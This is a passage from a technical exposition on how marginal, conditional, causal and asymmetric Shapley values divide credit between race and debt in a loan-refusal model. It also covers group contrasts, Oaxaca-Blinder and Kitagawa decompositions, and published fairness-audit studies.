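Two changes to the loan example show that an auditor cannot work out the direct and indirect effects from marginal or conditional SHAP scores, even with a correction.

In the first, race and debt are unrelated. The model stays the same and 40% of all applicants still have high debt, but the rate is now 40% in each group, so the indirect effect of race is zero. Marginal SHAP uses only the model and the overall rates, so its coalition values are still 15, 17, 27 and 29, and the applicant's scores are still 2 and 12. Since the same scores occur with an indirect effect of 8 points and with none, no correction to them could recover the indirect effect.

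In the second, race and debt are associated exactly as in the original table, but only because a common cause influences both. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a genetic predisposition that might make both obesity and sleep apnea more likely. Race again has no effect on debt. Conditional SHAP depends only on the model and the table, so its scores remain 3.5 and 10.5.

| How race and debt are related | Direct effect of race | Indirect effect of race | Marginal scores | Conditional scores | Causal scores |
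|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race affects debt | 4 | 8 | 2 and 12 | 3.5 and 10.5 | 4 and 10 |
| No relation | 4 | 0 | 2 and 12 | 2 and 12 | 2 and 12 |
| Common cause | 4 | 0 | 2 and 12 | 3.5 and 10.5 | 2 and 12 |

Running both marginal and conditional SHAP doesn't help either. If their scores differ, the auditor learns that the features are associated, but still can't distinguish the case in the first row of the table from the case in the last, because both have the same marginal scores and the same conditional scores.

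Causal Shapley values do separate direct from indirect effects, but only by relying on a causal graph that the analyst supplies. With the same model and data, an analyst who draws an arrow from race to debt gets 4 and 10, while one who draws a common cause gets 2 and 12. The calculation can't show which graph is right.

The first comparison is exact only for additive models. If the model contained the extra term 0.10AM, a heavier penalty for high debt when A = 1, the applicant's prediction would be 39% and the marginal scores for race and debt would be 5 and 16. If race and debt were unrelated, the scores would be 5.5 and 16.5. They change because the average prediction falls from 18% to 17% when fewer applicants have both A = 1 and high debt. Marginal SHAP scores therefore depend somewhat on the association here, but the change does not measure the indirect effect, since removing that effect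 raises the score for race.

### A longer chain

So far, the model has used race as an input. Many lenders would leave it out, and then the whole effect of race on the prediction is indirect. Suppose that race affects income, income affects debt, and the model uses only debt, predicting a 25% probability of refusal if debt is high and 5% otherwise. Income is low for 90% of applicants with A = 1 and 10% of the others. Debt is high for 65% of applicants with low income and 15% of the rest. High debt is then found among 60% of applicants with A = 1 and 20% of the others, as before, and race has a total effect of 8 percentage points and a direct effect of zero.

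An auditor can still include race and income in the list of features to explain. For an applicant with A = 1, low income and high debt, the prediction is 25% and the average is 13%, so there are 12 points to share. Rounded to one decimal place, the scores are:

| Version | Race | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Conditional or causal | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Causes first | 4 | 1 | 7 |

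Marginal SHAP gives race and income scores of zero because the model doesn't use them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that the path-dependent method for decision trees also gives zero to features outside the model, because the trees contain no information about them.

A score of zero for race therefore does not show whether race affects the prediction. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season influences rain and the use of a sprinkler, and these make the pavement wet. A method that ignores the causal links gives the season a score of zero, although a change of season would change the prediction.

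Conditional SHAP and causal Shapley values agree in this example, and both give race a third of the 4 points it contributes. Race adds those points only if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders. If income is already known, race gives no further information about debt, and if debt is already known, the prediction can't change. With k mediators in such a chain, race gets 1/(k + 1) of the points. An auditor could therefore shrink the score for race by recording the steps between race and debt in more detail, without changing the model or the effect of race on applicants.

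A duplicate feature has a similar effect. If the auditor of the original model adds monthly debt payments to the list, and these are high exactly when debt is high, the conditional score for race falls from 3.5 to about 2.7, by the formula Kumar and colleagues give for a redundant feature. The score falls because race now more often comes after one of the two debt features. Together, those features get about 11.3 points, compared with 10.5 for debt alone before. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different numbers in this way. Marginal SHAP avoids the problem if the model doesn't use the duplicate.

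In the chain above, conditional SHAP at least shows the auditor that race is related to the prediction. But the 1.3 points are a poor measure of the size of the effect, and a common cause could also have produced a nonzero score.

### Why one number per feature is too few

Much of the problem comes from efficiency, the axiom that the scores must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so a better rule for filling in unknown features would not solve it.

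In the original loan example, the applicant's 14 points consist of 2 from race directly, 4 from race through debt, and 8 from debt that race doesn't account for. The total contribution of race is 2 + 4 = 6. The total contribution of debt is 4 + 8 = 12, because raising the share of applicants with high debt from 40% to 100% adds 12 points to the average prediction. Each total correctly measures one feature's effect, but they add up to 18 rather than 14 because both include the 4 points from race through debt.

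The excess is the indirect term, which belongs to both totals because race affects debt and debt affects the prediction. Under efficiency, it can be counted only once. Marginal SHAP assigns it to debt, the race-first order assigns it to race, and causal Shapley values divide it equally between the two. Wang and colleagues similarly say that a method that scores features has to ignore either direct or indirect effects, or divide credit between them.

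Even if the analyst assigns the whole indirect term to race, they can't tell from the score how much of it is direct. In the loan example, race gets 6 points in the race-first order, with a direct effect of 4 points and an indirect effect of 8. Race would also get 6 points if it were unrelated to debt and the model added 12 points for race directly. An auditor needs to distinguish these cases to decide whether to change the model or investigate why debt differs by race.

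Heskes and colleagues instead split each score into a direct part, the change in the prediction when the feature itself changes, and an indirect part, the change when the unknown features respond. For the loan applicant, the causal score for race becomes 2 direct points and 2 indirect ones. The direct part is right, but the indirect part is only half of the 4 points that race contributes through debt. The other 2 points are still in the score for debt, where they count as a direct effect of debt.

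In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) split conditional SHAP scores in a similar way, without needing a causal graph. They argue that different people need different parts of the score. A convict assessed by a model that uses only past offenses should see that race has no direct influence on the model's output, although race may have affected the record through policing. A patient whose heart-attack risk depends on a high heart rate may want to know that obesity matters too, since losing weight could lower the heart rate.

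For the loan applicant, the method of Michiels and colleagues splits the 3.5 points for race into 1.5 direct points and 2 that work through dependence, and the 10.5 for debt into 10 and 0.5. The direct part for race is below the 2 points that marginal SHAP gives it because, in the debt-first order, the high debt already implies that A is probably 1. The half point for debt represents an influence through race that doesn't exist in the causal graph. As Michiels and colleagues acknowledge, neither set of parts adds up to the prediction on its own. Here the direct parts total 11.5 points and the parts that work through dependence total 2.5.

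An auditor who does not need efficiency can report that race contributes 2 points directly and 6 in total, and that debt contributes 12, with 4 points counted in both totals. To show those 4 points separately and keep the sum at 14, the auditor has to assign them to something other than a feature, such as the arrow from race to debt.

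## Whether group averages of SHAP scores recover the direct and indirect parts

In the loan example, one applicant's marginal SHAP scores don't depend on how race and debt are related, so they can't reveal the indirect effect of race. But an auditor usually has scores for thousands of applicants, and the average score for debt within a racial group also depends on how common high debt is in that group. In this example, the group averages recover both the direct and indirect effects exactly.

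### Subtracting one group's average from the other's

Under marginal SHAP, the score for race is 2 points for every applicant with A = 1 and −2 for everyone else. The score for debt is 12 points for an applicant with high debt and −8 for one with low debt. Since 60% of applicants with A = 1 have high debt, their average score for debt is 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 8 = 4. In the other group, 20% have high debt, so the average is 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.

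A feature's group contrast is its average score among applicants with A = 1 minus its average score among those with A = 0. The contrast for race is 2 − (−2) = 4 points, which equals the direct effect of race, and the contrast for debt is 4 − (−4) = 8 points, which equals the indirect effect. The contrasts always add up to the group gap, here 12 points, because each applicant's scores add up to the prediction minus the same base value.

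The other versions of SHAP divide the gap differently:

| Version | Group contrast of race | Group contrast of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4 | 8 |
| Conditional | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Causal | 8 | 4 |
| Race first, conditional or causal | 12 | 0 |
| Debt first, conditional | 3.3 | 8.7 |

These figures don't come from a published study. They follow from applying the formulas for individual scores to the four kinds of applicant.

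The result for marginal SHAP is consistent with the claim by Heskes and colleagues that marginal scores can represent only direct effects, because that claim holds for individual scores. The score for debt measures the direct effect of debt on the model's output, which is 20 points. Averaging the scores by group adds the other half of the indirect path, the link from race to debt. High debt is 40 percentage points more common when A = 1, so the average debt scores of the two groups differ by 20 × 0.4 = 8 points. The auditor can measure the difference in debt from the data but still has to assume that race caused it.

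The race-first order gives race full credit for its effect on an individual applicant's prediction, but comparing group averages of the scores then shows no role for debt. Revealing race moves the expected prediction to the average for the applicant's group. Revealing debt then adds the difference between the applicant's prediction and that average, and these differences average to zero within each group. With the conditional value function, this happens for any model and any relation between race and debt.

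The auditor also needs to use the same background data for both groups, meaning the rows from which the software draws values for unknown features. If the auditor runs marginal SHAP separately on each group, using that group's own applicants as background, every feature's average score is zero in both groups. The entire gap then appears between the two base values, 9% and 21%. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault in functional ANOVA, which splits a function into an overall average and parts for its inputs. When functional ANOVA is applied separately to two populations, it centers the parts on each population's own average, so inputs can appear to affect the outcome differently in each population even when the function is identical.

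An auditor with access to the model can find the 4 points for race without SHAP, so group contrasts are more useful for dividing the rest of the gap among the other inputs. They divide it by input rather than by causal path. If race affects income, income affects debt, and the model uses both income and debt, the effect of race that passes through income to debt appears in the contrast for debt.

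### The Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions

Social scientists were splitting group gaps in this way long before SHAP. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the history. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for comparing rates between two populations. One population may have a higher death rate because its members are older, because people of the same age die more often, or both. Kitagawa's formula separates the two parts:

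gap = Σ_k r̄_k (s_1k − s_0k) + Σ_k s̄_k (r_1k − r_0k)

Here k indexes categories such as age bands, s is the share of a group that falls in each category, and r is the group's rate within that category. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark the two groups, and a bar marks the unweighted average of their values. The first sum comes from differences in composition and the second from differences in rates.

In the loan example, the average predicted refusal rate is 7% for low debt and 27% for high debt. High debt is 40 points more common in one group, so composition accounts for (27 − 7) × 0.4 = 8 points. Within each debt category, the two groups' rates differ by 4 points, so differences in rates account for the other 4. These 8 and 4 points are also the group contrasts under marginal SHAP.

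Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published regression versions in 1973, unaware of Kitagawa's work and of each other's. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition fits a separate regression to each group, for example of wages on education and experience. It then splits the gap between the groups' averages into an "explained" part, which comes from differences in their characteristics, and an "unexplained" part, which comes from differences in the regression coefficients. Oaxaca interpreted the unexplained part as discrimination against women. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is the special case in which the outcome is binary, all the characteristics are categorical, and the regressions are linear.

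In the loan example, the explained part is 8 points and the unexplained part is 4. "Explained" means that the difference in debt accounts for those 8 points arithmetically. It doesn't mean that the lender was justified in using debt, or that the difference in debt is fair.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, 2026) argue that Shapley-value explanations aren't designed for this task because they explain a single function in a single population. This objection is weaker when the model takes race as an input. Setting the race code to 0 or to 1 gives two functions of debt, which take the place of the two regressions. If the model doesn't use race, the two functions are identical and the unexplained part of the gap in its predictions is zero.

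### When race changes the penalty for debt

Suppose that the model is

f(A, M) = 0.05 + 0.20M + 0.10AM

so that high debt adds 20 points when A = 0 and 30 points when A = 1, and race makes no difference to applicants with low debt. The average prediction is 9% for A = 0 and 23% for A = 1, a gap of 14 points. There are now two standard ways to divide it:

| Method | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
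|---|---|---|
| Change race first, then debt | 2 | 12 |
| Change debt first, then race | 6 | 8 |
| Group contrasts under marginal SHAP | 4 | 10 |

If race changes while debt stays as it is under A = 0, only the 20% with high debt are affected, so the direct part is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If debt has already changed, 60% are affected, so the direct part is 6 points. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that both divisions hold for any causal model without confounding, as special cases of a more general formula. The other 4 points arise only when race and debt change together, and they count as indirect in the first division and direct in the second. Marginal SHAP gives half of these points to each feature, so its contrasts are the averages of the two divisions.

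The same happens for any model with these two inputs. Let d(m) = f(1, m) − f(0, m) be the effect of race on the output at debt level m, and let p be the share of applicants with A = 1. If race comes first, marginal SHAP draws debt from all applicants, and the contrast for race is

p E[d(M) | A = 1] + (1 − p) E[d(M) | A = 0]

If race comes second, the model's output for an applicant with A = 1 is (1 − p) d(m) above the average for that debt level. For an applicant with A = 0 it is p d(m) below. The contrast is then

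(1 − p) E[d(M) | A = 1] + p E[d(M) | A = 0]

SHAP averages the two orders, and p drops out:

contrast of race = ½ E[d(M) | A = 1] + ½ E[d(M) | A = 0]

Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, derives the same expression by applying the Shapley value to the group gap itself, in a game with two players. One player switches the prediction function from one group's to the other's, and the other switches the distribution of characteristics. When the functions are linear, the result is the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with the average of the two groups' coefficients as the reference. The algebra above extends Koh's result from the gap to group averages of individual SHAP scores.

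The split is equal because the Shapley value always divides a joint effect equally among the features that produce it, as Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) show in *The Weighted Möbius Score*. Mediation researchers call the 8-point indirect effect above "pure" because it excludes joint effects, and the 12-point one "total" because it includes them in full.

With more inputs, an equal split does not always give the average of the two divisions. If a penalty applies only to applicants with A = 1, high debt and low income, race may get a third of the joint effect instead of half. The auditor can restore the two-way result by treating all the inputs other than race as one player. Koh does something similar with Owen values, the grouped variant of Shapley values. He first splits the gap between the prediction function and the characteristics as a whole, then divides the characteristics' part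 among them individually.

### What averaging the two divisions can hide

Averaging makes sense when the two divisions roughly agree, but they can give an effect opposite signs. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues tested how often this happens in data on deaths among intensive-care patients. They compared men with women in 139 subsets of the data, using each sex in turn as the reference group. With linear regression, the explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets, though either estimate was significant at the 5% level in only 2 of these. With TabPFN, a more flexible model that uses a transformer pretrained for tabular data, the counts rose to 76 and 19.

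In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference, they reduced it by 0.7 points, although that estimate was not statistically significant. The Shapley average is a 0.7-point increase in the gap, which hides the fact that the two estimates have opposite signs. Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report both estimates.

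A lending model can produce a more troubling case. Suppose that race lowers the predicted probability of refusal by 4 points for applicants with low debt and raises it by 6 points for those with high debt:

f(A, M) = 0.09 − 0.04A + 0.20M + 0.10AM

The direct effect is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2 points under the debt distribution of applicants with A = 0, and 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 6 = +2 points under that of applicants with A = 1. The group contrast for race under marginal SHAP is therefore zero, even though changing the race code changes the score at every debt level. An auditor with access to the model should report the effect of that change at each debt level as well as the average.

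### When a common cause links race and debt

If a common cause accounts for the whole association between race and debt in the original loan example, race has no indirect effect, but the marginal contrasts are still 4 and 8. The contrast for race still measures its direct effect, but the contrast for debt no longer measures an effect of race.

Causal Shapley values give the same contrasts, 4 and 8, even if the auditor draws the correct graph. For any scores that satisfy efficiency, the contrasts must add up to the full gap of 12 points, but race has a total effect of only 4. Zhang and Bareinboim's formula includes a third component, the spurious effect, which is the gap that would remain if everybody had A = 0. Applicants who actually have A = 1 would then have an average prediction of 17%, and the others 9%, so the spurious effect is 8 points. If race caused only half of the difference in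 debt, the indirect and spurious effects would be 4 points each, but the marginal contrasts would still be 4 and 8.

The 8 points for debt have a causal meaning regardless of why debt differs between the groups. If high debt became as common among applicants with A = 1 as among the others, and no other input changed, the gap in the model's predictions would fall from 12 points to 4. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) develops this interpretation for actual outcomes rather than model predictions. Its method estimates how much a racial gap would shrink if an intervention equalized a characteristic such as education, whether race or history produced the difference in that characteristic.

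Jackson and VanderWeele's main example is the wage gap between Black and white men in a long-running US survey. In an earlier analysis, controlling for test scores removed 72% of the gap in log wages. But that analysis did not adjust for childhood socioeconomic status, which affects both test scores and wages. Jackson and VanderWeele treat the link between race and childhood status as a result of slavery and Jim Crow, not as an effect of a person's race. After adjusting for childhood status, they estimate that equalizing test scores alone would remove 66% of the gap, equalizing childhood status alone would remove 26%, and equalizing both would remove 74%. The last figure is less than the sum of the other two because childhood status affects wages partly through test scores.

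An auditor who has the model can find how debt affects its output without such an adjustment, but would need one to study lenders' actual decisions. A real policy to reduce debt might also change other inputs.

### Why the mean absolute score understates the direct effect

Analysts usually summarize SHAP scores across a dataset with the mean absolute score, which drops the signs before averaging. These averages rank features by importance, but the average for race is smaller than the direct effect, even under marginal SHAP.

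In an additive model where race adds β points, the marginal score for race is β(1 − p) for the share p of applicants with A = 1, and −βp for the rest. If β is positive, the mean absolute score is

p × β(1 − p) + (1 − p) × βp = 2p(1 − p)β

In the loan example p is 0.5, so the mean absolute score is 2 points, half of the 4-point direct effect. Half is the maximum, and the share shrinks as the groups become more unequal in size. If only 7.5% of applicants have A = 1, the mean absolute score is about 14% of the direct effect, or 0.6 points. Each member of the minority still faces the 4-point penalty, but most applicants have a value of A close to the average, so their scores for race are small.

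The mean absolute score for debt doesn't measure the indirect effect either. In the loan example it is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.6 points, while the indirect effect is 8. The score reflects how much debt varies among all applicants, not how it differs by race, so it would still be 9.6 if debt were equally common in both groups. An auditor who compared race's score of 2 with debt's 9.6 would conclude that race accounts for about 17% of the combined importance, although a third of the group gap is direct.

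Ignoring signs does have one advantage, which is that it can help an auditor detect that a model uses race when the group contrast is zero. In the model whose race penalty changes direction with debt, the group contrast for race is zero but the mean absolute score is 1 point.

### Published breakdowns of fairness gaps

Two published methods use signed group contrasts. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the SHAP documentation, subtracts men's average score from women's for each feature. The differences add up to the group gap in the model's output, also called the demographic parity difference. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) builds the comparison into the value function. It multiplies the model's output by a weight that is positive for one group and negative for the other, computes Shapley values for the result,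 and averages them over everyone. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, this gives the same group contrasts with the opposite sign, so the loan example would give −4 and −8.

The tutorial simulates 10,000 borrowers whose risk of default doesn't depend on sex. In one scenario, women's incomes are under-reported by up to $30,000. The model predicts a higher risk for women, and SHAP attributes most of the difference to reported income. According to the tutorial, SHAP would give the same result if women really earned less, so the auditor needs other evidence to decide whether to correct the data.

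Contrasts can also reveal problems that cancel out in the overall gap. In another scenario, errors in women's job histories raise their predicted risk, while missing records of their defaults lower it. The average predictions for women and men are nearly equal, but the contrasts show two large differences in opposite directions. Zhang and Bareinboim simulate a more extreme case, in which direct and indirect effects of about 80 percentage points each nearly cancel, leaving a gap of less than one point.

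The model in that scenario doesn't use sex, but it picks up the under-recorded defaults through a shopping score correlated with sex, so the contrast appears on that score. When the tutorial adds sex as an input and retrains the model, this contrast moves to sex, while the one for job history does not move. The tutorial concludes that the first problem lies in the recorded defaults and the second in the job histories. This check is useful, but it compares two models, and only the retrained one has a direct effect of sex.

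Begley and colleagues show that a protected attribute can score zero while a large gap between groups remains. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The score for sex fell to zero, and the scores for marital status and relationship rose. But the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap between men and women in the predictions fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points.

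The zero correctly measures the direct effect on the output. But the relationship feature records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which is nearly the same information as their sex, so the model can treat men and women differently without using the sex code. Begley and colleagues point out that retraining can move the contrasts from one feature to another but cannot reduce their sum without reducing the gap.

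## Shapley values that use a causal ordering

To give race credit for its effect through debt, an auditor has to specify that race comes before debt. With two features, that is the only relationship to specify. A real lending model may have dozens of inputs, and nobody knows how all of them affect one another. Asymmetric and causal Shapley values can both use partial knowledge, for example that race and age come before income and debt.

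### Computing scores from a partial order

For asymmetric Shapley values, the analyst discards every order that puts an effect before its known cause and averages over the rest. Suppose a model uses race, debt and age, and the auditor knows only that race precedes debt. Three of the six orders remain: race-debt-age, race-age-debt and age-race-debt. Debt follows race alone in one of them and follows both other features in two, so

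score of debt = ⅓ [ v(race and debt) − v(race) ] + ⅔ [ v(all three) − v(race and age) ]

van de Wiel and colleagues calculate such weights directly for each coalition, because there are usually far fewer coalitions than orders. The saving can be large. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, study mobile-network data with ten groups of features. The causal graph allows 1,134 orders, but only 62 different sets of groups can come first.

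*Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for graphs in which each feature has at most one direct cause, and a method that samples allowed orders at random for other graphs. It also shows that a causal order can make the calculation easier. Suppose one feature causes all the others, which are otherwise unrelated. Conditional SHAP is then intractable in general, even for a model that uses a single feature. Asymmetric values remain feasible for simple models such as decision trees, because the common cause always comes first and the other features are independent once it is known.

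To compute the causal Shapley values proposed by Heskes and colleagues, the analyst sorts the features into ordered groups called chain components. Features in earlier groups may affect those in later ones, but the analyst makes no claim about the order within a group. If a group has more than one feature, the analyst must say whether its features remain associated, once the earlier groups are known, because of a common cause, which makes the group "confounded", or because they influence each other.

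Suppose an auditor puts race and age in one group, and income and debt in a later one. The auditor attributes the association between race and age to a common cause, such as a region's migration history, and assumes that income and debt affect each other. To find v(debt), the expected prediction when only debt is known, the software would proceed as follows:

1. Draw race and age from the population. Debt comes later, so setting it does not change them.
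2. Draw income from its distribution among people with that race, that age and the applicant's debt.
3. Run the model on these values and the applicant's debt, then average the outputs over many draws.

If the auditor had instead attributed the link between income and debt to a common cause, step 2 would ignore the applicant's debt. In general, the unknown features of each group come from one of two distributions:

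confounded group: P(unknown features in the group | earlier groups)

mutual group: P(unknown features in the group | earlier groups, known features in the group)

Heskes and colleagues' formula draws the unknown features of a confounded group jointly, since their common cause still links them. The pseudocode in their supplement instead draws these features independently of one another, which matters when the model's output depends on how they combine.

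Marginal and conditional SHAP are special cases of this procedure. Heskes and colleagues prove that putting all the features in one confounded group gives marginal SHAP, and putting them all in one mutual group gives conditional SHAP. For the applicant with A = 1 and high debt in the loan example, the auditor's assumptions give these scores:

| Assumption about race and debt | Score of race | Score of debt |
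|---|---|---|
| One group, common cause | 2 | 12 |
| One group, mutual influence | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Race before debt | 4 | 10 |

The procedure also assumes that no hidden variable affects features in different groups. If one does, the data may not determine what an intervention would do. Two papers address this problem for do-Shapley values, which use interventions to explain an outcome variable. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) allows hidden common causes as long as the graph and data still determine the result of every intervention the calculation needs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that, with d features, it is enough to check this condition for the d interventions on single features instead of for all 2^d coalitions.

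### Splitting each contribution into direct and indirect parts

Heskes and colleagues' method splits the causal score for race into 2 direct and 2 indirect points by calculating an intermediate average prediction each time a feature joins a coalition. For this calculation, the new feature takes the applicant's value, but the features still outside the coalition keep their old distribution. The direct part is the change from the old average prediction to the intermediate one, and the indirect part is the change from the intermediate prediction to the new one.

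In the loan example, the intermediate value for race is 17% if race comes first, because the race code is 1 but only 40% of applicants have high debt. If debt comes first, no unknown features remain that could change in response to race.

| Order | Direct part of race | Indirect part of race |
|---|---|---|
| Race first | 17 − 15 = 2 | 21 − 17 = 4 |
| Debt first | 29 − 27 = 2 | 0 |
| Average of both | 2 | 2 |

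The average loses half of the indirect contribution, but the race-first order keeps all of it. An auditor who combines the race-first order with this split gets 2 points for the direct contribution of race and 4 points for the indirect contribution, the same values as in the causal graph. For an additive model with a correct graph, this combination correctly separates the two contributions. The score for debt is then 8 points, the part that race doesn't account for.

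### Four causal structures

Heskes and colleagues compare the versions on four causal structures that produce the same data. The model uses only the second of two associated features, so the first can affect the prediction only through the second. The table shows how much of that possible indirect contribution each version credits to the first feature:

| Version | First causes second | Second causes first | Common cause | Each affects the other |
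|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | None | None | None |
| Conditional | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Asymmetric, conditional | All | None | Half | Half |
| Causal | Half | None | None | Half |
| Asymmetric, causal | All | None | None | Half |

If a lender's model used debt but not race, the amount at stake for an applicant with A = 1 would be 4 points.

In the two middle columns, the right answer is "none", because setting the first feature would not change the second. Only marginal SHAP and the two causal versions get both columns right, and marginal SHAP does so because it gives "none" in every column. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric version fails when the two features share a cause. It uses causal knowledge only to choose the orders, and a shared cause doesn't put either feature first, so both orders count. The conditional value function then treats the association as an effect.

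When the first feature does cause the second, the causal version that averages over orders gives it half of the credit, and the version that puts causes first gives it all. Heskes and colleagues turn to psychology to choose between them. Some theories say that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which fits the average over orders. Others say that people blame the root cause when events unfold in time, which fits the cause-first order. They say user studies are still needed. But an auditor who wants to measure an effect has a different reason to choose the cause-first order: it gives race its total contribution.

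### Experiments on census and bicycle data

In their census experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features in the causal ordering. They scored each feature's contribution to the probability that the model gave to each person's correct answer, then averaged the scores over the data. The averages show how much each feature adds to accuracy, defined here as the chance of being right when the answer is drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities.

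Sex had a small score when all orders counted equally, but in the cause-first orders it had the largest score of any feature, worth about 3% of accuracy. This is more significant than it sounds, because the twelve features together can add at most about 21 percentage points. About 76% of people in the data earn less than $50,000, so guessing at random in proportion to the overall rates would be right about 64% of the time, while the model is right 85% of the time when it picks the likelier answer.

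The score for sex rises because sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. The experiment clearly shows how much credit later features can receive. It doesn't establish that sex causes the differences in those features, because the conditional value function would also credit sex for an association that came from a common cause or from the way the survey selected people. Common causes are less of a concern for sex than for race, which is associated with family history and region.

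Heskes and colleagues trained a tree model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They put the long-term trend first in the causal ordering, followed by two variables for the time of year and then four for the weather. They treated the time-of-year variables as confounded and the weather variables as affecting one another.

The two 13-degree days described earlier were October 10 and December 3, 2012, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP gives both days nearly the same scores and assigns almost all the credit to temperature. The asymmetric scores assign most of the credit to the season. Causal Shapley values assign credit to both season and temperature, and they differ between the days.

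This example shows what each version does, but not which scores are accurate, because nobody knows the true effects. The choice of version matters less when features are only weakly related. In Heskes and colleagues' second dataset, on dementia, marginal and causal scores were quite similar.

In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on simulated data with known effects. For each feature, they calculated how the prediction would change if an intervention moved the feature from a baseline to its actual value. They checked whether each method's scores ranked the features in the same order as these effects. For features with no causes among the inputs, as would usually be the case for race, causal Shapley values matched the order almost perfectly, and conditional SHAP matched it much less closely.

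This is better evidence than the bicycle example, but it has two limits. The causal Shapley values were calculated from the true equations behind the data, which an auditor would not have. A ranking also does not show the size of the effects, so a method that credited every cause with half of its effect would still get a perfect result.

### When features interact

Asymmetric Shapley values can change abruptly when the analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, so the average output is ½. When the output is 1, each feature gets a score of ¼. If the analyst then states that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½, even though the link between the features has zero strength.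 The first feature alone gives no information about the output, so the second gets all the credit.

Heskes and colleagues also trained neural networks on XOR data, varying the strength of the link between the two features. The asymmetric scores showed the same jump, while the causal Shapley values of the two features moved apart only gradually as the link grew stronger. The researchers conclude that averaging over all orders is much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

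The original loan example would show no jump, because its model is additive. A jump does occur in the model where high debt adds 20 points when A = 0 and 30 points when A = 1. Suppose that 40% of each group has high debt. For an applicant with A = 1 and high debt, the ordinary scores are 3.5 for race and 16.5 for debt. If the auditor puts race first, the scores become 2 for race and 18 for debt, even though race has no effect on debt.

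Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would negate the benefits of their method, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because putting race before debt is correct even if race does not affect debt. A better reply is that the lower, race-first score is the correct total contribution of race, averaged over levels of debt. Changing race from A = 0 to A = 1 would raise the average prediction by 4 points, because the extra 10-point penalty applies to only 40% of applicants. Half of all applicants already have A = 1, so the contribution relative to the average is 2 points. This score is a poor guide to the effect of race on this particular applicant, who has high debt and receives the full penalty.

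Sun and colleagues object to the cause-first order for a related reason. Race has a direct path to the prediction, and that path does not come before the one from debt. But the cause-first order gives race no credit for how its direct path combines with the applicant's actual debt.

Kelen and colleagues show that interactions between features can also undermine the search for root causes. They measure how much of the variation in an outcome each feature explains. In one of their examples, the outcome is the square of the sum of two independent, equally important features. The feature that comes first in the ordering gets a quarter of the explained variation, and the other gets three quarters. They then construct a version in which the first feature causes the second, and the root cause still gets only a quarter.

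The problem also occurs in real data. Kelen and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities from two features: the share of residents aged 12 to 29 and the share of men who had never married. The first explains 7.58% of the variation on its own and the second 9.22%. Together they explain 22.70%, which is more than the sum of these figures, although one would expect less because the two features are strongly correlated. If age comes first in the ordering, marital status gets the remaining 15.12 percentage points, far more than it explains by itself.

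To fix this, they use a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature and so excludes interactions. The two crime features then explain 10.83% together, and marital status gets only 3.25 points after age. Kelen and colleagues prove that with such a model, the order makes no difference to independent features. The guarantee is weaker for dependent features, because two features that contain the same noise with opposite signs can be nearly useless alone but predict perfectly together, even in an additive model. They found no such case in their data.

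The loss of accuracy from using an additive model varies. On the crime data, the additive model left 41% of the variation unexplained, compared with 38% for an unrestricted model. On air-quality data from five Chinese cities, the additive model left 83% unexplained and the unrestricted model 63%. The remedy has a more basic drawback for an auditor. The lender has already chosen its model, so scores from an additive replacement would describe the replacement rather than the model the lender uses.

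### Credit divided between a cause and its mediator

Averaging over all orders avoids the sudden jumps, but it leaves part of race's indirect contribution in the score for debt. Heskes and colleagues justify this by arguing that debt-first orders represent a real scenario, in which someone sets the applicant's debt before considering race. In that scenario, race can affect the prediction only directly.

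This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it makes the score for race a poor measure of its effect. In the loan example, race gets credit for only half of its indirect contribution, and for less when the mediators form a chain. An auditor who wants the full indirect contribution has to put race first in the ordering, but then any joint effect of race and an applicant's own debt may appear in the score for debt.

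### Learning the graph from data

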